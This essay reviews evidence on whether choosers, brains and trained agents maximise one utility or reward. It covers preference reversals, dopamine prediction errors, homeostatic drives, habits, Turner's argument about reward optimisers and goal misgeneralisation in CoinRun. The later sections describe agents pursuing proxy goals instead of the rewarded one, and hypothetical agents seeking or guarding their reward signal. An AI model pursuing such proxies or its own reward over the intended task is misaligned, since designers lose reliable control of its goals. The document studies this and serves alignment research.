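In a preference reversal, people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. A typical experiment uses a safe bet, such as an 8/9 chance of winning $4, and a long shot, such as a 1/9 chance of winning $40. Many people choose the safe bet but ask for more money to give up the long shot.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this effect in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. They later found the same effect among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that psychologists' experimental methods caused the effect, but in 1979 they reported that it persisted when they paid real money and controlled for other explanations.

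Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot but values the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. A trader could sell them the long shot for $6, let them swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for $3.50. The person would have lost $2.50 and would own neither bet.

A common explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they name a price, but pay more attention to the odds when they choose. On this view, the two questions lead people to construct different rankings, and neither is obviously the real one. The budget experiments would not detect this because all their questions have the same format. A person could score 1 in every experiment and still reverse their preferences when asked for a price.

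### Consistent choices that expected utility cannot fit

A choice can satisfy GARP and still be plainly bad. Suppose two accounts are equally likely to pay out, and a point costs 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Someone with a budget of 5 buys 1 point in the first and 2 in the second. This purchase alone satisfies GARP, which only rules out contradictions between purchases. But 2 points in the first account and 1 in the second would give the same chances of the same winnings for 4, leaving 1 to buy an extra third of a point in each account. No expected utility function that rises with money fits the purchase.

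Economists call this a violation of dominance, because the alternative offers better winnings with the same chances. A person can make this mistake and still choose consistently. Choi and colleagues point out that someone who always puts everything in the first account satisfies GARP, because they are maximising the points in that account. But whenever that account is the more expensive one, they could win more with the same chances by putting everything in the other account.

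In Dembo and colleagues' experiment with three accounts, 63.1% of students scored above 0.95 on the CCEI. When the utility function also had to respect dominance, 28.0% did, and when it had to be an expected utility function, 16.1% did. For most students, the independence axiom was a smaller problem than the more basic requirements. This result also counts against the main alternatives to expected utility, such as the current version of prospect theory, which relax independence but keep dominance. The Allais questions may make independence seem like the main problem because Allais designed them to challenge it, whereas this experiment used random budgets.

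Consistent choices can also fail to fit expected utility because of how people treat unknown probabilities. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analyse an experiment in which account 2 pays out with a known probability of 1/3. Accounts 1 and 3 share the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Suppose someone makes these two purchases:

| Round | Prices in accounts 1, 2 and 3 | Points bought | Cost | Cost of the other round's purchase |
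| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 11 | 13 |
| Second | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 11 | 13 |

Neither purchase was affordable in the other round, so the choices satisfy GARP. But in the first round, the person bought more points in account 2 than in account 1, even though account 2 cost twice as much. Someone maximising expected utility would do that only if they thought account 1 had a probability below 1/3. The second round implies the same about account 3. These two probabilities must add up to 2/3, so they can't both be below 1/3.

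A utility function that penalises unknown odds can fit both purchases, and the person may dislike not knowing the odds. No single model was best for all 154 participants. Twenty satisfied GARP exactly, and none fitted expected utility exactly. At the looser standard of a score above 0.9, expected utility fitted 28.6% of them, and a broad class of models that lets people treat known and unknown odds differently fitted 68.2%.

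### Predicting the next choice

Consistent choices can support predictions even if nobody knows how the chooser made them. The shopper bought 4 apples and 2 pears on Monday, and 2 apples and 4 pears on Tuesday. Suppose that on Wednesday every piece of fruit costs 1 and they have 6 to spend. If they spend it all and still satisfy GARP, they must buy between 2 and 4 pears. Buying 5 apples and 1 pear, for example, would violate GARP. They would be choosing it over Monday's basket, which would also cost 6, but on Monday they paid 8 for that basket when 5 apples and 1 pear would have cost 7.

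The prediction holds whether the shopper maximises a utility function or follows a rule that mimics one. As with the two robots at the fork, an experimenter can tell the two possibilities apart by changing the problem. Suppose apples and pears cost 1 each and two shoppers each have 12 to spend. One splits every budget in half, and the other maximises the number of apples times the number of pears. Both buy 6 of each. Now the shop doubles the apples of anyone who pays for at least 8. The first shopper still buys 6 of each, for a product of 36. The second pays for 8 apples, receives 16 and buys 4 pears, for a product of 64. Taking the offer would not prove that a shopper had calculated anything, because someone who takes every bulk discount might do the same.

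## Brain and behaviour experiments on reward and drives

Neuroscientists can look for something like a utility function more directly than by observing what a shopper buys. They can record from an animal's brain while it learns, and change its bodily needs to see how it responds. Their best evidence that the brain represents reward as a single number concerns dopamine, a chemical that some midbrain neurons release into many other parts of the brain.

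### Dopamine and reward prediction errors

Many reinforcement learning methods adjust a learner's value estimates in proportion to the reward prediction error, which is

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

where r is the reward received and V is the learner's value function. Suppose a light always comes on shortly before an animal gets juice worth 10, and ignore discounting. At first the animal doesn't expect the juice, so the error is 10 when it arrives. After training, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 10, so the error of 10 now comes with the light. The juice itself produces an error of 0, because the animal expected it. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −10.

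Midbrain dopamine neurons respond to unexpected juice. Once an animal learns that a light predicts the juice, they respond to the light instead, and they fire less than usual if the expected juice doesn't arrive. One theory is that dopamine signals reward prediction errors, the differences between received and expected reward. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call this theory one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though not without controversy.

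If dopamine does signal reward prediction errors, it matters what scale the rewards are on. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, compared dopamine responses with utilities measured from the same animals' choices. They had two monkeys choose between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble between two equally likely amounts, and found the guaranteed amount that each monkey liked as much as the gamble. On one day, a gamble between 0.1 ml and 1.2 ml was worth a guaranteed 0.76 ml. If 0.1 ml has utility 0 and 1.2 ml has utility 1, then 0.76 ml has utility 0.5. They used more gambles to measure the rest of the utility curve, which then predicted how the monkeys valued 12 new gambles.

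Both monkeys' curves were steepest in the middle, so a little extra juice added more utility to a medium drink than to a small or large one. The researchers then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without having to choose. Winning any of these gambles brought 0.15 ml more than the average:

| Gamble | Slope of the utility curve | Dopamine response to winning (effect size) |
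| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

The neurons' three responses followed the extra utility. If they had tracked the amount of juice, they would have been about equal. This supports the mechanism claim much better than consistent choices do, because a quantity calculated from an animal's choices also appears in a signal that probably trains the animal.

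The evidence is weaker for losses, because responses to losing a gamble didn't significantly track utility across all the neurons. This may be because the neurons fire slowly at rest and have little room to fire less. The experiment also used only juice, so it can't show that juice, warmth and company share a scale. Stauffer and colleagues do cite earlier work in which dopamine responses put different types of reward on one scale. Other findings suggest a less uniform signal. In *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (2026), dopamine reflected reward size at 17 of 37 recording sites in monkeys' striatum, a deep brain region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about particular features of a reward.

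### Many needs, one distance

A theory of prediction errors doesn't explain why juice is rewarding in the first place, or why it is more rewarding to a thirsty monkey. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model offers an explanation, since the reward in it is the fall in the animal's drive. For several needs at once, they calculate the drive as

D = (|d₁|ⁿ + |d₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the deviations of water, salt and other variables from their set points, and n and m are adjustable constants.

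If n and m are both 2, D is the straight-line distance. An animal that is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of salt then has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5. If it drinks 3 units of water, only the salt deficit remains, so the drive falls to 4 and the reward is 1. If its salt had been in balance, the same drink would have reduced the drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. An unmet need for salt therefore makes water less rewarding.

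If drive is the straight-line distance from the set point, an animal that lacks only water gets the same reward from every unit of water until it reaches that point. Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m so that a drink is worth more to a thirstier animal. If n is 4 and m is 2, this animal's drive is the square of its deficit. One unit of water is then worth 16 − 9 = 7 when the animal is 4 units short, and 4 − 1 = 3 when it is 2 units short.

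The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable requires the animal to discount later rewards. Suppose one animal's drive falls from 5 to 0 and stays there, while another's rises from 5 to 9 and then falls to 0. Without discounting, both receive a total reward of 5, because the second gets −4 when its drive rises and 9 when it falls. The dangerous detour therefore doesn't reduce its total reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second animal receives only −4 + 0.9 × 9 = 4.1, less than the 5 from the direct route.

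The theory can also explain why animals act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers body temperature. When researchers gave animals a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, the drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal also learns to warm itself at the signal, because this reduces its total deviation from the set point.

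All these results fit one reward function, provided it depends on the body's state as well as on what the animal receives. Some feeding experiments fit less easily. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes studies in which rats could press a bar to pump food directly into their stomachs. In some of these studies, the rats didn't press the bar unless they also tasted saccharin. Keramati and Gutkin can explain this by supposing that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a food will reduce the drive. Food that bypasses the mouth would then produce little reward.

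The dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein are harder to explain. They kept eating their usual meals and became obese, although their drive for food should have been close to zero. The theory could still hold if the brain doesn't fully register calories from a vein, but then the "distance" is between the set point and the brain's estimate of the body's state, which could be badly wrong.

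### The Dead Sea salt experiment

A change in the body can also reverse the value of something. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats that had never lacked salt. A lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt water about three times as strong as seawater into the rat's mouth. A different lever and sound preceded sugar water, and a third lever preceded nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

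After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again, without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. Their interest in the other two levers didn't increase, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active.

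The rats didn't taste the strong salt solution in their new condition until later that day. They then licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something pleasant, about 40 times as much as on any earlier day. After several days with free access to salt, they had largely lost their attraction to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

Standard temporal-difference learning, which learns values from reward prediction errors, can't produce this behaviour. If training had given the salt lever a negative value, that value could rise only after something turned out better than expected, but the rats approached the lever before anything good had followed it. Adding the body's salt level to the learner's description of its situation doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the learner would have no experience of a severe deficiency. It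 would have to estimate the lever's value from situations in which the lever was always followed by a bad outcome.

Planning ahead might not help either. A rat could remember that the lever leads to salt, but if it judges the salt by how good it was in the past, it will still expect something disgusting. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats must have remembered the sensation of saltiness separately from its value. When the lever appeared, their brains combined this memory with their current need for salt.

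*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) had already proposed a formula for this, in which a factor κ represents the body's present state and adjusts the learned value of a cue. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary temporal-difference learning. For hunger, the model can multiply the value of a food cue by κ. For salt, the lever's learned value is −1, and multiplying it by a positive number can't make it positive, so the model adds the logarithm of κ instead. If κ is 7.4, its logarithm is about 2, and the lever's value changes from −1 to +1. The formula describes the reversal, but the modeller still has to decide which cues each bodily state affects and by how much.

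*Reward Bases* (2024) describes another solution, in which the learner stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights them according to the body's state. Suppose a lever predicts 2 units of salt and no sugar. If the weight on salt is −1 when the body has enough and +1 when it has too little, the lever's total value changes from −2 to +2 as soon as the weight changes. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) models salt appetite, including under deficiencies the animal has never experienced, with a utility function that depends on the body's state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) applies Keramati and Gutkin's theory to dopamine.

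The salt experiment is compatible with a single reward function, as long as the function makes salt bad when the body has enough and good when it doesn't. But it shows that these rats weren't relying on one stored number for how good each thing had been.

### Needs that rats have to learn about

However, rats don't always know what they need. In an experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested them when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Sugar water would have quenched their thirst, but they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats had been given sugar water and pellets while thirsty before they saw the lever or chain. In the same test, these rats strongly favoured the lever. Psychologists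 call this incentive learning, because the rats have to learn from experience how good something is in a particular bodily state.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has tried to explain why salt-deprived rats knew what to do while thirsty rats didn't. In his account, the brain learns a general prediction of how well things are going, which can reflect distant consequences. It also learns many narrower predictions, such as "a salty taste is coming", which weaken quickly with delay or distraction. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to these narrow predictions according to the body's needs.

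The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, so the lever could trigger a strong prediction of a salty taste. The innate circuits then made that prediction attractive because the body needed salt. A rat that presses a lever for sugar water has to walk to the drink and push open a flap to get it. On Byrnes's account, these extra steps leave the link between the lever and the taste too weak to reach the innate circuits. The rat has to rely on its general prediction, and it had never tasted sugar water when thirsty.

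Balleine's results provide good support for the importance of delay. He trained some rats to press a lever for food while they were hungry, then tested them when they were full. They pressed the lever often but rarely opened the flap to the food tray. Rats trained when full and tested when hungry did the opposite, pressing slowly but opening the flap often. The flap was much closer to the food than the lever was. The flap may also have smelled of food, but a later, more careful experiment on delay found a similar difference.

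In a 1983 experiment, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. Pressing a lever opened the salt-water door for some rats and the plain-water door for others, while the remaining door opened by itself from time to time. When the researchers later made the rats crave salt, the craving made them press the lever more, but both groups pressed it equally often, so the craving didn't direct them to the action that had produced salt. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage made the rats expect salt and become eager to do something, and the lever was an obvious thing to press.

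Byrnes isn't certain of his explanation of the salt experiment. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt at times and had eaten slightly salty food, so they might have generalised from that experience. A learner that stores values could then have behaved as the rats did, though it would have had to generalise from a faint taste to one that had always disgusted it.

The rats that, when full, pressed the lever but ignored the flap are a bigger problem for a single objective than the salt-deprived rats. A reward function that depends on hunger gives food one value at any given moment. If the food is worth having, the rats should open the flap, and if it isn't, they shouldn't press the lever. A single reward could still have trained both responses if the lever's learned value was out of date. But an observer who assumed the rats were choosing well would infer that they wanted food from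 the lever but not from the flap.

### Wanting and liking

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that dopamine makes rewards and the cues for them attractive. They call this attraction "wanting", with quotation marks to distinguish it from a conscious desire based on what someone expects. "Liking" is the pleasure of the reward itself, which researchers can measure in rats from the facial reactions and paw licking that follow a sweet taste. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine produces neither this pleasure, which people often attribute to it, nor the learning that follows from the pleasure.

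"Liking" and "wanting" usually go together, but *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes ways to separate them. Researchers have found several "hotspots" in rats' brains, each about a cubic millimetre, where injections of opioids and some related chemicals double or triple "liking". Dopamine never has this effect. The same injections outside a hotspot can make a rat "want" food more without "liking" it more, and sometimes the rat "likes" it less.

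Some drugs for Parkinson's disease directly stimulate dopamine receptors. At least 15% of patients who take them, especially at high doses, develop compulsions such as gambling, shopping or sex. These patients don't seem to enjoy the activities more than before, and the compulsions typically fade when they reduce the dose or stop. Conversely, many people with schizophrenia say they enjoy ice cream as much as anyone does, although they attach little value to the pleasures in their lives.

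These findings leave dopamine's role in dispute. On the prediction error account, dopamine changes what an animal will value later, while Berridge and Robinson argue that it changes what the animal pursues now. The salt experiment favours a role in present motivation, but it didn't measure dopamine directly. It recorded increased activity in the brain region that contains dopamine neurons and in several connected regions. Dopamine could also have both effects.

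One reward function could fit the behaviour of a patient who gambles compulsively if it depended on whether the drug was active, but the rewards would then represent the strength of the patient's urge rather than their enjoyment. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the utility that drives a decision from the utility that a person predicts, experiences or remembers. Someone with an addiction may feel a strong urge to take a drug while expecting and getting little pleasure from it. Anyone who claims that the brain maximises reward therefore needs to specify which kind of utility they mean, and a helper who infers reward from behaviour could easily satisfy a person's urge without benefiting them.

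### Habits

Psychologists use devaluation tests to find out whether an animal acts to obtain a particular outcome. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and then offers the lever again without delivering any food. If the rat presses less, it is probably taking the food's new value into account, and psychologists call its behaviour goal-directed. If it keeps pressing as before, they usually call the behaviour a habit. The experimenter has to withhold food during the test because receiving unwanted food could teach the rat to stop pressing.

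More training makes habits more likely. In 1982 Adams reported that rats with extensive practice at pressing a lever kept pressing after the outcome lost its value, like the robot with the table entry "fork: right", which kept going right after the reward there had shrunk. But Balleine's full rats show that a rat can also fail the test while acting for the sake of the food, if it hasn't learned that food is less good when it is full.

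One explanation of habits is that the brain has a separate learning signal for repetition. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for an action prediction error, which measures how unexpected an action was, regardless of its result. If a mouse hears a sound and its brain predicts a 0.6 probability of going left, then going left produces an error of 0.4. After the mouse has gone left many times, the probability might be 0.95 and the error 0.05.

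Their mice heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right for water, depending on whether most of the tones were low or high. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the opposite side from the recording site. Several findings matched an action prediction error:

- The response shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in how the mice moved.
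- It grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound that went with a familiar movement.
- It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected, whereas dopamine in another part of the striatum did.

The researchers then used light to trigger extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the same choice when they heard the same kind of sound. However, they didn't come to prefer places where they received the stimulation, and it didn't bias their choices when they could choose freely without a sound. This is strong evidence that the signal was not simply a reward.

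A learner can't learn a task from a signal that only reinforces repetition. In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a learner with only this signal kept choosing left and right at random, because it repeated whatever it had done before. A learner with only reward prediction errors succeeded, and one with both signals learned faster. It first learned from reward which action to take, and repetition then strengthened that action. Mice in the study showed a similar change. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it increasingly affected the mice's choices once they were getting more than about 65% right.

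This arrangement would explain why habits survive devaluation, since the repeated action no longer depends on the value of its outcome. Greenstreet and colleagues argue that these associations preserve what worked over the long term and make the animal less sensitive to brief changes in reward. The tail of the striatum may also have other functions, since other laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in the same mice.

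A single reward function can describe the task the mice had to solve, but it can't represent this second learning signal. Someone could fit a habit by adding a reward for the lever press itself, much as a function can reward each movement of the twitching robot. The added reward would fit the rat's presses after devaluation but misdescribe how the rat learned to press, because the animals didn't seek the signal that strengthened the habit.

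### Prediction errors without reward

Dopamine also responds when an animal learns about things that have no value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, presented rats with pairs of neutral cues. Cue A always came before B, and C always came before D. The rats got no food and didn't have to do anything.

At first, each cue produced a burst of dopamine in two parts of the striatum. The bursts shrank as the cues became familiar, but those for B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank more than those for A and C. To check that this depended on prediction, the researchers reversed the order for another five rats, so that B came before A and D before C. The response to B and D returned at once, although the cues were as familiar as before.

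Next, the original rats learned that B led to food and D didn't. In the final test, they looked for food more during A than during C, although neither had ever been paired with food. They had apparently combined "A leads to B" with "B leads to food". When the researchers inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, the rats still distinguished B from D but no longer distinguished A from C. The inactivation also disrupted dopamine responses in one of the two striatal regions, specifically the responses that depended on this inference.

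Costa and colleagues conclude that dopamine is a general teaching signal, and that reward is only one of the things animals can learn about from it. If they are right, it would be a mistake to treat the total amount of dopamine as the brain's reward. The experiment didn't test whether the rats would work to hear surprising cues, so it doesn't support keeping that interpretation by counting surprise as rewarding, as engineers sometimes do to make a learner explore. An animal doesn't have to pursue the prediction errors that help it learn which events follow others.

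These results are still compatible with a single reward function, because an animal that maximises reward would benefit from knowing that A leads to B in case B later leads to food. The results mainly show that the animal's brain learns much more about the world than the value of each cue.

### Simulated animals with separate drives

If the brain doesn't combine its drives into one reward, it still has to choose one action at a time. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared two ways to do this in a simulation. An agent moved around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. It had to keep four internal levels near a set point of 5, and each level fell slowly at every step. Staying in one corner would satisfy one need while the other three grew.

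One design used a single neural network and Keramati and Gutkin's combined reward. The other used four smaller networks with the same total number of adjustable parameters. Each of the four was rewarded for only one need but received all four levels as input. To choose an action, the agent added the values that the four networks gave to each move. For example, if the water network gives left a value of 5 and right a value of 1, and the food network gives left 0 and right 3, the totals are 5 and 4, so the agent goes left. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes this design as a set of independent sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action.

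The single network needed a long period of random exploration to do well, but the four-network agent did at least as well as the best single networks with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need provides exploration for the others: when the water network determines where the agent goes, the food network learns about places it wouldn't have visited. The four-network agent also reached stable levels sooner. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had experienced. The single network then had trouble maintaining the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the four-network agent was barely affected.

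A later paper by the same team, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, reported similar benefits in various environments. These simulations show that separate drives can be a good design, but not that animals use it.

The 2022 comparison changed the rewards as well as the number of networks. With the constants that Dulberg and colleagues used (n = 4 and m = 2), an agent short of 3 units of one resource and 4 of another has a combined drive of √(3⁴ + 4⁴) ≈ 18.4. Filling the smaller deficit reduces this to 16, so the single network receives a reward of about 2.4. The separate network for that need would receive 3² = 9, however large the other deficit was. Some of the separate networks' advantage might therefore come from the different rewards. A fairer test would give the single network the sum of the four separate rewards.

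Each network in the four-network agent estimates the return it would get if it alone controlled every later move, but the other networks also influence those moves. The totals that decide the agent's moves therefore need not match the value of any plan it will carry out. An observer who watched the agent keep all its levels near 5 could still reasonably describe it as minimising one overall distance.

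## Training experiments with small agents

Neuroscientists have to infer what an animal's brain treats as reward, but engineers write an artificial agent's reward themselves. After training, they can put the agent in a new situation and compare what it pursues with what they rewarded. Most of these experiments use small networks that play simple video games, because researchers can train many of them without much computing power and then examine their internal workings.

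### What one reward changes

In policy-gradient training, the agent takes an action, and the learning rule then makes that action more or less likely in similar situations. The basic rule is

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction of change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. The learning rate α and the return G determine how far the parameters move in that direction.

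Suppose an agent can go left or right, and its policy has one score for each action. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its score. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a 50% chance. The agent goes left and receives a reward of 1, with nothing to follow, so the return is also 1. With a learning rate of 0.1:

- The score for left rises by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05.
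- The score for right falls by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
- The scores now differ by 0.1, so the probability of left is 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or about 52.5%.

A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to about 55%, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 47.5%.

The reward appears only in the learning rule, so the network does not need to receive, store or predict it. Rewards for actions that the agent never tries do not affect the network.

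Many methods add a critic, which estimates the expected return, to the actor, which chooses the actions. The update uses the difference between the actual return and the critic's estimate, much like a reward prediction error. If the robot at the fork tosses a fair coin, the correct estimate there is about 1.7. Going left brings a return of 1, which is about 0.7 less than expected, so left becomes less likely even though its reward was positive. Engineers can discard the critic after training, because the actor doesn't need it to choose actions.

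### Would the trained agent pursue reward?

In a 2022 essay, Alex Turner uses this picture of the update to argue that trained agents will not mainly value reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

Someone could train a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, with each press triggering an update to the robot's network. The network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the update strengthens responses such as "if there is rubbish in front, pick it up". The update can't strengthen plans to press the button, because the network doesn't contain any. If the robot later comes to understand the button, it could work out that pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish. If it already cares about clearing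 rubbish, it would have a reason not to press the button.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main aim.

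Some theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually learn the policy that maximises reward. Turner argues that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

One objection is that some algorithms plan explicitly over predicted reward. The Go program AlphaGo simulated continuations of a game, scoring wins as 1 and losses as −1, and favoured moves that led to wins. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, and accepts that an idealised planner called AIXI would maximise reward. But practical planners usually rely on learned estimates of value, so a chess program that overvalues pawns will go after pawns even if this loses games.

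Another objection is that a policy-gradient method can train a network to become a learner itself. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to choose left. If an engineer freezes its parameters and moves the reward to the right lever, it keeps choosing left. The engineer then trains another network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, while repeatedly changing which lever gives the reward. Once trained, this network will switch levers after a few unrewarded choices, even with its parameters frozen.

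A policy-gradient method can therefore produce an agent that follows the reward when the reward moves. However, the agent needs rewards among its inputs, and a simple rule such as "switch after five failures" could explain its behaviour. We also can't tell from this example whether the agent is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because its task is to pull the rewarded lever, so doing the task and getting the reward are the same thing. The critics who use this example concede that a planning algorithm can also produce an agent that doesn't maximise reward.

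Other critics expect capable agents to learn to predict reward and use those predictions to choose plans, as people may do when they think through an important decision. But people do not fit this account well, since many say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences, and some sacrifice their lives for others. The critics reply that people estimate future reward crudely and that a better planner would come closer to maximising it. They admit that this argument is theoretical and that they have no experiment to support it.

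Turner expects capable agents to value reward, but only weakly and alongside other things. The essay adds that training on many tasks could strengthen this interest in reward. Thoughts about reward could help in every task, so they might be reinforced more often than thoughts about mazes, which help only in mazes. Both sides therefore accept that the learning rule alone doesn't determine what a trained agent pursues.

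### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ended the episode and gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agent saw only pixels. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

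The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue something other than what its designers had rewarded. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward gave the agent no reason to learn one rather than the other.

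An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. The agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

The result fits Turner's point that training selects for whatever accompanies reward, but it doesn't settle the dispute about capable agents. An agent that wanted reward and assumed the reward was at the right-hand end would also run right. The agent in the experiment had no memory and did not receive the reward as an input, so it could not discover that the end of the level no longer gave reward.

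Researchers also need a way to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues no goal, because any behaviour, including the twitching robot's, maximises some utility function. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path through a grid. The first is that the agent is heading for a particular square, with occasional random moves. The second is that it follows a fixed table that lists an action for each type of square it might be facing.

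Langosco and colleagues tested this method on paths they had generated. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced the paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The method avoids the twitching robot's trick because it considers only goals of the form "reach this square". They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow, and that choosing which goals to consider is hard.

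### Which goal the agent learned

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other tasks:

| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in a maze | Reward for reaching cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Line in a maze | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
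| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

Opening a chest uses up a key, so keys were scarce and useful during training, but half of them were useless in the test. The agent sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

The CoinRun agent could have learned either to go right or to go to the wall where the coin used to be. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time.

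The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. An agent choosing actions to maximise those estimates should have stopped at the permeable wall or come back, so someone who used them to infer the agent's goal would have predicted its behaviour there wrongly. One training run with one correct reward had produced an actor that went right and a critic that valued positions near the wall most highly, and neither tracked the coin.

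### How many exceptions are enough?

One remedy is to vary the coin's position across training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and that randomising more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

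Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents on three tasks in simple grid worlds. They varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal required different behavior. With ordinary training, agents in two of the tasks learned the substitute goal unless at least about 10% of levels were of this kind. In the third task, about 1% was enough for agents to learn the intended goal.

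A theorem in the same paper explains why an agent can still learn to go to the corner when a few training levels put the cheese elsewhere. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best policy, so if it stops within 0.01 of the best return, it may stop at this one. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which policies the network learns most easily.

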